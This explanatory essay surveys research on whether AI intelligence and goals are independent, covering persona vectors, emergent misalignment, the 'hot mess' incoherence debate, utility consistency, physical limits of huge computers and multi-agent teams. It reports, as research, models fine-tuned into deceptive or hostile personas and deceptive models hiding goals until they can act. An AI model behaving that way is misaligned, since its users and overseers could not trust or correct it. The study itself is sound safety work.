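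Subliminal learning gives some support to structural accounts of intelligence because the form a preference takes depends on the rest of the network. If a preference were a separate part with a standard format, the same numbers should install it in any model. But this evidence comes from only one unusual way of transmitting a preference. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text, and a developer who wants a model to like cats can train it on sentences about liking cats.

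### Character as a direction

It is also possible to change a trait without any retraining. As a language model works, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activity. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a character trait corresponds to a direction in this activity, which they called a persona vector. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers find it by comparing average activity when the model shows the trait with average activity when it doesn't:

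v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

Researchers can then add some multiple of v to the activity while the model is writing. Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in frank ones. Then v would be the difference, (4, 0). Adding half of v to an activity of (3, 2) gives (5, 2), which should make the answer more flattering, and subtracting half gives (1, 2), which should make it franker. Researchers can also monitor how far the activity moves in the direction of v, without changing it, as a warning that the model's character is changing.

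This looks like good evidence for the practical form, since someone can adjust a goal-like trait without changing the weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. If the model's activity drifts too far from what is typical of the assistant, the method pushes it back to a minimum level. But it has to do this in several layers at once to be useful, so the role is not stored in one place.

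Some patterns of activity inside a model also control much more than one trait. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified one that makes a model misaligned when researchers strengthen it. In the training text, this pattern responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers call it a "toxic persona" and interpret it as representing a whole character with consistent traits. This may be why training a model on insecure code can affect its answers about friendship. The training may strengthen a character who would write such code, along with that character's other habits. Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process itself, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question open.

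Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. When they strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They could also return a misaligned model almost to normal by adjusting its patterns.

A model's 62% rate of villainous answers does not show whether it is as capable as before. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the OpenAI work on restoring good behavior did not check whether the models could still do their tasks. The fine-tuning results of Domingues and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence about ability than these steering demonstrations, although steering shows more directly that the trait can be increased or decreased.

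### Whether human text brings human values

Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He reasons that people mostly condemn murder and theft in their writing, so a model that predicts what they would write "will by default give ethical answers". He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

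This can be read as a claim about how models behave if nobody interferes. The results partly support it. Models trained on secure code or good answers did not become broadly misaligned, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed even when its training was harmful. The reason may be technical, since the fine-tuning method reached less of that model's unusual network. But most of these models had also been trained to be helpful and safe, so their good behavior doesn't show the effect of human text alone. Even before the harmful training, the models that Domingues and colleagues studied gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the questions about deception. Those questions are designed to elicit deception, so the rates don't measure how often the models deceive people in general, but they are hard to reconcile with ethical answers by default.

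Heylighen's argument from the frame problem leads to a stronger prediction, that a model would be overwhelmed if its knowledge were separated from its values. Fine-tuning made several models more deceptive and more hostile to people, but they could still do mathematics and follow instructions about as well as before. Concern for people therefore doesn't seem to be one of the values these abilities depend on.

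He could fairly reply that the misaligned models had kept most of their human values, including their sense of what is relevant to a question. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the misaligned patterns, they found stories about villains and domination. Villains are human characters, and a capable villain is very good at noticing what matters. The experiments replaced one kind of human character with another and didn't produce a mind with no human values, so they can't show whether such a mind would be overwhelmed.

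Heylighen seems to be right that a language model's values come largely from human writing, but human writing contains cruelty and deceit as well as kindness. A developer can apparently change a model's values quite a lot within this range without lowering its test scores much. An aim that appears nowhere in human writing would be a better test of the orthogonality thesis, though if Millidge's argument is right, a model would probably need more training to acquire it.

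### Tendencies and final goals

All these experiments measured tendencies, such as how often a model gives deceptive answers or names a certain animal. A tendency to say things is weak evidence of a final goal, since an actor who plays a murderer every night reliably says terrible things without wanting to kill anyone.

In subliminal learning, even "preference" may be too strong a word for what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked something, such as owls, so they can't show whether the student came to like owls or only became more likely to mention them. A teacher that hated owls would help to separate the two. If its students also named owls as their favorite animal, they would have picked up only the topic.

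Millidge's distinction between planning and stored shortcuts suggests why final goals are hard to find in trained neural networks. A planner evaluates its options with a reward function before every decision, and its goal is whatever that function rates highly. A learned policy skips this evaluation and repeats and extends behavior that was rewarded in training, so it may act as if it had a goal in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. Language models are mostly policies in this sense, though Millidge regards their step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of planning. Heylighen says that they have "acquired preferences" and take their goals from users.

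The experiments therefore support a limited version of the practical form. Developers can change a model's tendencies while its scores on standard tests stay about the same, but the change often affects behavior they did not intend to alter. Whether they could change a final goal in the same way depends on whether these models have one. To find out, researchers could give a model many tasks in which the same outcome required different actions, some of which had drawbacks. A model with that outcome as its final goal would keep finding ways to bring it about from one attempt to the next.

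## Whether larger models act more consistently

A model that tried to stay switched on one day and didn't care the next, purely by chance, would have no clear place on the goal axis of Bostrom's graph, however intelligent it was. Such inconsistency would not refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is only about possible agents, but it would change what people should expect from real systems. A very large model might pursue a bad goal relentlessly if models become more consistent as they grow, or fail in ways that serve no goal if they become less consistent.

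### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the usual fear of a misaligned superintelligence tacitly assumes the machine will be "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues its goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this, because people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine their own goals. He hypothesized instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

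To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey of 14 people, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed 60 entities, which included AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. One person did two of these tasks, but nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent were usually those that the other group ranked as less coherent.

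The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions, including whether an entity seems to pursue one fixed goal and whether it avoids undermining itself. Someone with a dozen unrelated projects might do badly on the first and well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein adds that people may fail to understand what intelligent creatures are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we can explain fewer of its actions.

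A less coherent agent could also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 50% has an effectiveness of 50. The survey can't show whether total capability or the fraction applied coherently would change faster in a superintelligence, and it measured opinions rather than behavior.

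### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms owns two bathroom scales. One always reads 72. The other reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Both are always wrong by two kilograms, so both have an average squared error of 4, but only the scale that always reads 72 is wrong in a consistent direction. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the inconsistent part variance:

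error = bias² + variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this formula to language models. (Sohl-Dickstein was one of the colleagues.) They define error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = variance / error.

This measure is 0 if a model's errors are entirely consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent. It does not indicate how large the errors are.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
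|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The larger model is better in every respect its users would care about. Its consistent errors (bias) fell by a factor of 15, and its variance also fell. Its error-incoherence tripled only because the bias fell by a larger factor than the variance.

On programming tasks, a model's error-incoherence can rise just because the model improves. Take a single software test that a model passes in a share p of its attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

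error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p),

and error-incoherence is simply p. A model that passes 30% of the time gets 0.3 and a model that passes 90% of the time gets 0.9, although most people would call the better model more consistent. Over many tests this need not happen, since a model that always passes some tests and always fails the others has an error-incoherence of 0.

### More reasoning, more varied mistakes

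The experiments took place in summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They also repaired real software in SWE-Bench and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

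One answer can't show whether a model would make the same mistake again, so Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 per question. For science and general knowledge, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each. When they asked Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, it changed its answer on almost every try. This case isn't typical, because they picked it as one of the most variable. Still, a model whose final goal was to stay switched on would be unlikely to answer this way.

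In every setting where they could measure error-incoherence, it rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so for those they converted the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text) and measured how far the vectors spread out. With few exceptions, the spread also grew with longer reasoning.

Models think longer about harder questions, which might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but had much higher error-incoherence, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain that result. Other explanations remain possible, such as that for some questions a long argument can lead to several answers, while a short one may make only one plausible.

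The result does not follow just from models making more mistakes on more complex tasks, because more mistakes do not automatically mean higher error-incoherence. In the example of a single software test, a model that fails more often has lower error-incoherence.

Raising the limit on reasoning improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. At that rate, averaging four answers from the larger model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't undo an action such as sending an email in order to average it with other attempts.

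### Mixed results with size

The main evidence on size comes from Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how much reasoning they required. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

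The rise with size was clearer in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

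If that were true of language models in general, an imperfect but very capable model would be more likely to fail at the right goal than to pursue a wrong one skillfully. The researchers say their results suggest a future in which AI sometimes causes something like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Criticism, reply and revision

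*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that the researchers define incoherence in a technical sense and then draw conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors and could still steadily work against human interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. One commenter pointed out that random play is the best strategy in some games, so an ideal rock-paper-scissors player's unpredictable losses would look like incoherence.

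RobertM also thinks the abstract describes the size results selectively. It reports that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most comparisons coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in the Gemma 3 family on four of five question groups. The artificial task is doubtful evidence about goals, because its smallest networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else.

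A member of the research team replied beneath RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team member also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. A later reply apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, saying that two of the three comparisons between intelligence and error-incoherence showed a robust positive relationship.

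That defense is weak, because the two are the 2023 survey and the artificial task. Only one of the three used language models, and its results were mixed. The finding about length is much stronger. RobertM did not dispute it and said the paper could honestly have reported it.

They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to pursue a hidden goal. RobertM said the paper assumes models aren't deceptive. The team member replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, which would count as bias. This is right in principle, but the bias would show up only in a test where the hidden goal affected the model's answers. A deceptive model would have no reason to answer chemistry questions wrongly, so its errors on them would reveal nothing about its hidden goal.

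Hägele and colleagues have revised their work, but they corrected the terminology more than the conclusion. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" in many places where it used "incoherence". In the revised blog post, a claim that scale does not bring "supercoherence" has become a claim about errors, and a new paragraph explains that the method works only for tasks with well-defined targets. The post also describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". But the paper's abstract still includes the sentence about several settings and the prediction that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

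Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, expected the conclusion to enter discussions of how to govern AI. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines into a single number at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different remedies.

### Choices that fit a single ranking

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had found in *Utility Engineering* that larger models were more consistent. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

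In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The more accurately this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the closer the model comes to having one stable ranking.

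The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, became rarer. Random preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

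Larger models also seemed to treat some outcomes as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues described pairs of situations that led to a good result with different probabilities, such as 70% and 20%. More capable models had preferences between the situations that more closely matched what those probabilities implied. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead. This is some evidence that models distinguish instrumental from final value, at least in the choices they state.

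These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. If a model chooses a parrot over a goldfish in 60% of its answers, a utility function can describe this as a slight preference for parrots, even though the model chooses the goldfish in the other 40%. Mazeika and colleagues looked for order in a model's average choices, while error-incoherence measures how much its individual answers vary around an average. A model's average choices could therefore become more orderly while its individual answers remain erratic.

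The utilities of larger models also grew more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models learned from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation than intelligence leading all agents to the same goals. Researchers would need equally capable models with very different training data to tell these explanations apart.

### How stable the preferences are

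*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replicated the finding that coherence rises with capability, using new material and choices between real tasks instead of stated opinions. It also mentions a study of similar choices that found only moderate coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven recent models on four subjects. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so they are clearly more than noise.

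This consistency may still have little to do with what models work for. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by using their preferences and found no reliable effect, which raises doubt about how strong those preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4o's choices implied it valued lives in some countries more than in others, although it might deny this if asked directly.

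*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries also changes with the context in which people deploy it, even though its weights stay the same. If each context has its own orderly ranking, a utility function fitted in one context is weak evidence of the model's general preferences.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 statements from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, in which whatever made the outcome desirable grew steadily stronger. For example, a series might run from a slightly less polluted river to one clean enough to drink from. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, so its seven win rates should satisfy

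p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

On average, only 59.5% of the series passed, although the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two directly. Larger models did not consistently do better. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

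This test is very strict, because one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure. If a model's seven win rates were all different and in random order, it would pass about once in 5,040 tries, so even the lowest score in the study, 10.1%, shows a lot of order. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that ignores the differences between versions can pass, for example by choosing the river every time, however polluted. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, 80.1%, but whose choices changed unusually little as the outcomes improved.

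Ajayi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that coherence simply grows with size, but their results do not show that models have no stable preferences. Scores varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, a larger model trained on the same text might reason better without becoming more consistent in its values.

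### Keeping at a long task

An agent can't finish a long task without a certain amount of consistency. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in 90%. An agent that notices its mistakes and repairs them can manage with a lower rate. Some of the people who commented on RobertM's post therefore found it odd to expect growing incoherence from an industry that is working hard to make models stick to longer tasks.

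The industry has made progress on consistency. GPT-6 Astra had to pursue an objective over a long series of actions to get its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, although some of its consistency came from an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

Success of this kind is compatible with the finding that errors vary more on longer tasks, since a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more erratic. But it weakens incoherent errors as evidence that future models will be too disorganised to carry out a plan. Sticking to a task is still different from having a final goal, because a model can pursue a puzzle's objective steadily for hundreds of steps and then work just as steadily for a user who wants something else.

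In the later reply to RobertM, the team member argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, because trends in AI performance have often continued from small systems to very large ones. This is reasonable for the relationship between length and error-incoherence, which appeared in several models and kinds of task. Size shows no single trend to extend. (All these studies also tested one model at a time, whereas the parts of a system spread over many machines would have to stay consistent with one another.)

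Even a reliable trend could reverse if developers trained a model on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias that comes from failing to learn the training objective from bias in the objective itself. They expect better models to reduce the first kind along with variance, but a better model would learn a bad objective more faithfully. Suppose all the remaining bias of the larger model in the table came from a badly chosen objective, and a still larger model had a tenth of its variance. Total error would fall from 0.08 to 0.026 and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23, so most of the remaining error would come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers chose tasks where they believe the training objective was about right, so their measurements can't show how often this would happen.

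## Distance, wiring and coordination in very large systems

A single model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. In a system spread over many machines, the parts can also act inconsistently with one another, because each may be using information that the others don't have. If intelligence belongs to an organised whole, as structural accounts hold, adding parts should add intelligence only while the parts stay integrated, which requires each part's results to reach the others in time to affect what they do.

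Coordinating the parts of a system gets harder as it grows. Signals take longer to arrive, and the wiring takes up room that could have held processors. Parts also have less time for other work when they are exchanging messages. Chollet expected bottlenecks outside a machine's "brain", but these would be inside it. If the structural objection is right, a growing system will at some point gain little from new parts, or will in effect become several thinkers.

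### The time a signal takes

Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed, c, is about 300,000 kilometers a second. In a spherical computer of radius R, no two points are more than 2R apart, so a signal moving at the speed of light takes at most 2R/c to get from one part to another.

The average takes more work. Write m for the average distance between two random points inside the sphere, and s for the average distance from a point on the surface to a random point inside. Now let the radius grow by 1%. All the distances grow in proportion, so m rises by 1%. But the volume rises by about 3%, so there is roughly a 6% chance that one of the two points lies in the new outer layer, in which case the average distance between them is s instead of m. Both descriptions must give the same increase:

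0.01m = 0.06(s − m), so m = 6s/7.

(This becomes exact as the growth gets smaller.) To find s, take any point on the surface. The points inside the sphere at a distance r from it form a curved cap with an area of 2πr²(1 − r/2R). Averaging r over all these caps, from r = 0 to r = 2R, gives

s = ∫ r × 2πr²(1 − r/2R) dr ÷ (4πR³/3) = 6R/5.

The average distance is therefore 6/7 × 6R/5 = 36R/35, and the average signal takes 36R/(35c), about 3% longer than light takes to travel one radius. Anders Sandberg uses both formulas in his essay on planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

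For a computer the size of the Earth, with a radius of 6,371 kilometers, the average signal delay is about 22 milliseconds and the longest about 42. These delays are no longer than those in a human brain, which Sandberg puts at between a few milliseconds and 100. However, the two systems differ in how much each part could do during a delay.

| | Time for one step | Delay across the system | Delay in steps |
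|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 1 nanosecond | about 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Human brain | 10 milliseconds | a few to 100 milliseconds | 0.1 to 10 |
| Earth-sized computer at one gigahertz | 1 nanosecond | about 22 milliseconds | 22 million |

If time were stretched so that each step lasted a second, an average message across the Earth-sized computer would take more than eight months to arrive. To keep the longest delay to one step, a gigahertz computer could have a radius of at most 15 centimeters, or half that if every request needed a reply. An Earth-sized one would have to slow to about 25 steps per second.

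Heat may force a large computer to slow down. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface. Sandberg calculates that a sphere kept below 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts, can have a radius of at most 29 centimeters if it produces 100 watts per cubic centimeter, or two kilometers if it produces as much heat per unit volume as brain tissue. Pumping coolant through the sphere would help, but the pipes would take up space, so signals would have to travel farther.

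Sandberg also considers circuits that waste much less energy when they run slowly. At 3% of full speed they would produce a thousandth of the heat, so the sphere's radius could be 1,000 times as large. By his formulas, the slow machine would do about 30 million times as much computing in total. The regions whose parts could stay in step would be about 30 times as wide, but the machine would contain some 30,000 times as many of them. It would be far more powerful than the small machine but less unified. This is roughly what the structural objection predicts, except that the loss of unity does not stop total computing from growing.

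### Room for the links

Suppose a sphere of radius R contains n processors, each with a fixed number of long-distance links of fixed thickness. The average link is about R long, so the links take up a volume proportional to n × R. The sphere's volume is proportional to R³, so n can't keep growing faster than R². Doubling the radius gives eight times as much space but allows only about four times as many processors, and links fill most of the remaining space.

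Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, described a design of this kind called Zeus, a 9,000-kilometer sphere of diamond-like material. Its processors and memory form an outer layer only 1.35 kilometers thick. Optical links fill the interior, which is over 99.9% of the volume. They take up this much space even though the design limits long-range links to 1% of the total and usually relays signals between distant processors through a few others.

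Zeus is a hypothetical design, and thinner links would change the figures. A designer could also leave out more of the long links, but the parts would then be less well connected, which is the problem the structural objection raises.

Animal brains face similar trade-offs. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that in most mammals, larger brains have larger nerve cells that sit farther apart. The fibers between them are longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker fibers carry signals faster, but doubling a fiber's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. Fibers also take up a larger share of the volume in larger brains. Communication already accounts for four-fifths of the energy the human cortex uses.

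Large brains partly solve this problem by dividing into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this is mainly a way to cope with size rather than a sign of intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. (This is weaker evidence about wiring than it seems, because a cow also has a much larger body to control.)

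Primates are an exception because most of their nerve cells stay small as the brain grows. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many nerve cells. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only 60% more nerve cells, so a rodent with as many as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. The size at which wiring becomes a problem therefore depends on the brain's design, and an engineer has more freedom to change a design than evolution does.

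There is also some evidence that the benefits of long links outweigh their drawbacks. A 2014 brain-imaging study found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if intelligence depends on integration as well as on the number of parts.

### Where more agents helped and where they hurt

Nobody can test a planet-sized computer, but researchers can give a task to several AI agents and see whether they do better than one. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 such comparisons, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared single agents with teams of four types:

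- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the problem as equals.
- **Hybrid:** there is a coordinator, but the agents can also talk to one another.

Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so it could not outperform the agent just by doing more work. The table compares the best and worst types of team with a single agent on each kind of task.

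| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and team types, the average effect was −0.3%, so extra agents were about as likely to hurt as to help. The results depended mostly on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, separate agents could read the news, read company filings and look at operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three steps to make a stone wall: look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting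 to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

Discussion also used up the budget. The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents n, roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents this predicts about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. On the average budget of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words), the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the team of ten about 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of more than three or four agents have too few tokens per turn to reason well. But this limit follows from the fixed budget, and a company could pay for more tokens for a larger team.

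They also report that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical term behind it failed their strictest test and discussion between agents still helped a little with office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### How errors spread

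Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams but by only 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors, estimated from records of the agents' reasoning, measure how much extra work the mistakes led to, not how many tasks the agents failed. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks and independent teams failed 63%, about 1.2 times the rate. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the multiplication of errors did not clearly predict how well a team did.

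The difference between the types of team is still informative. Single agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, and a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. But more communication was not always better, since coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where messages could take many more routes.

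Communication can fail even between two agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that when each agent in a pair saw only part of a problem that either could have handled alone, the pair did worse than a single agent. The agents failed to ask each other for facts they lacked, or did not combine what they knew before answering. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, describes similar failures in a study of seven systems for running teams of agents. These systems often did barely better than single agents, and rewriting the instructions was not enough to fix the failures.

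A coordinator can greatly improve results when the parts of a task interfere with one another. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), three agents each planned routes for some of the robots in a shared space. When a coordinator corrected each agent's objective to account for the others, the team avoided collisions in every run and found better plans than a single agent planning for all the robots. Without the corrections, the agents rarely avoided collisions. On a larger task, six agents with a coordinator searched only about twice as fast as one agent.

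### Larger teams and shared mistakes

If every agent talks to every other, the number of conversations grows with the square of the team's size. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that the number of messages grew this way in small teams, but that the growth then leveled off. In teams of two, each agent sent the other about three messages. In teams of eight, each agent sent an average of 1.27 messages to each of the others, and the messages were shorter. Communication therefore stayed manageable only because each pair shared less.

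It is hard to name a best team size. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine and found that an older Google model did best with seven agents, while copies of a stronger model that discussed the task did best with fewer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) shows that the best size can depend on what the added agents do. A strong model led teams of up to 16 cheaper ones to reproduce a program without seeing its code. Extra agents that wrote or checked code stopped helping after four. Extra planners kept helping because they brought back new information about how the program behaved. With 16 planners, the team came within 1.4 points of one made up entirely of the stronger model, at 70% lower cost. Letting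 the agents message one another did not improve the results.

New members are also less useful if they think like the old ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula for the effective size of a team of N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, 30 agents count as 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can count as more than two. In one experiment, 30 copies of a small Qwen model debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Their answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents, and the copies mostly agreed before the debate began.

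On mathematics problems, debate reduced the team's effective size from about six to 1.8. Much of the lost variety had little value, since many of the differing answers were wrong. But debate did not help the team. Individual agents often corrected their mistakes during debate, but they did about as well when they reviewed their own answers without seeing anyone else's.

Averaging the answers doesn't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a mixture of three model families had a higher effective size than any of their teams of identical copies. But more varied teams don't always perform better. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and without one they scored 2 points higher.

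### Slow goals and loose collectives

These results support the structural prediction for tasks in which each step depends on the last, at least for recent models in small teams. They don't show that large systems must be weak. A delay matters only if the situation changes before the message arrives, and many goals don't require such fast responses. A system that planned to fill a valley with paperclip factories over 50 years would lose nothing if messages between its parts took a day to arrive.

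Sandberg suggests that a very large system could be a hierarchy. Small groups of parts would stay closely synchronised and think fast, while the groups exchanged results more slowly. The system as a whole would work more slowly than its parts, much as a government can take years over a policy while its officials make decisions every minute. Human organisations show that such collectives can be powerful, since they design and build airliners, which no single person could do.

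Some goals hardly need integration. Bostrom's AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay could give every machine its own stretch of beach and add up the totals at the end. A very large system would be much less suited to a goal that required a long chain of dependent decisions. Its structure can therefore make it better at some goals than at others, as Bennett argues about bodies. But this doesn't rule out any goal, because a large system could leave the tightly connected decisions to one compact part and use the rest for work that divides easily.

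Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which distance affects very differently. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than other animals.

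Distance restricts a speed superintelligence the most. To a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person, a delay of 22 milliseconds would feel like six hours, so it would have good reason to stay small. A collective superintelligence could be very large, provided its work divided well and something caught its members' errors. How much distance would limit a quality superintelligence depends largely on how many of its parts would have to work closely together, which nobody knows. Since the human brain is small, there is no obvious reason why a much better mind would have to be the size of a planet.

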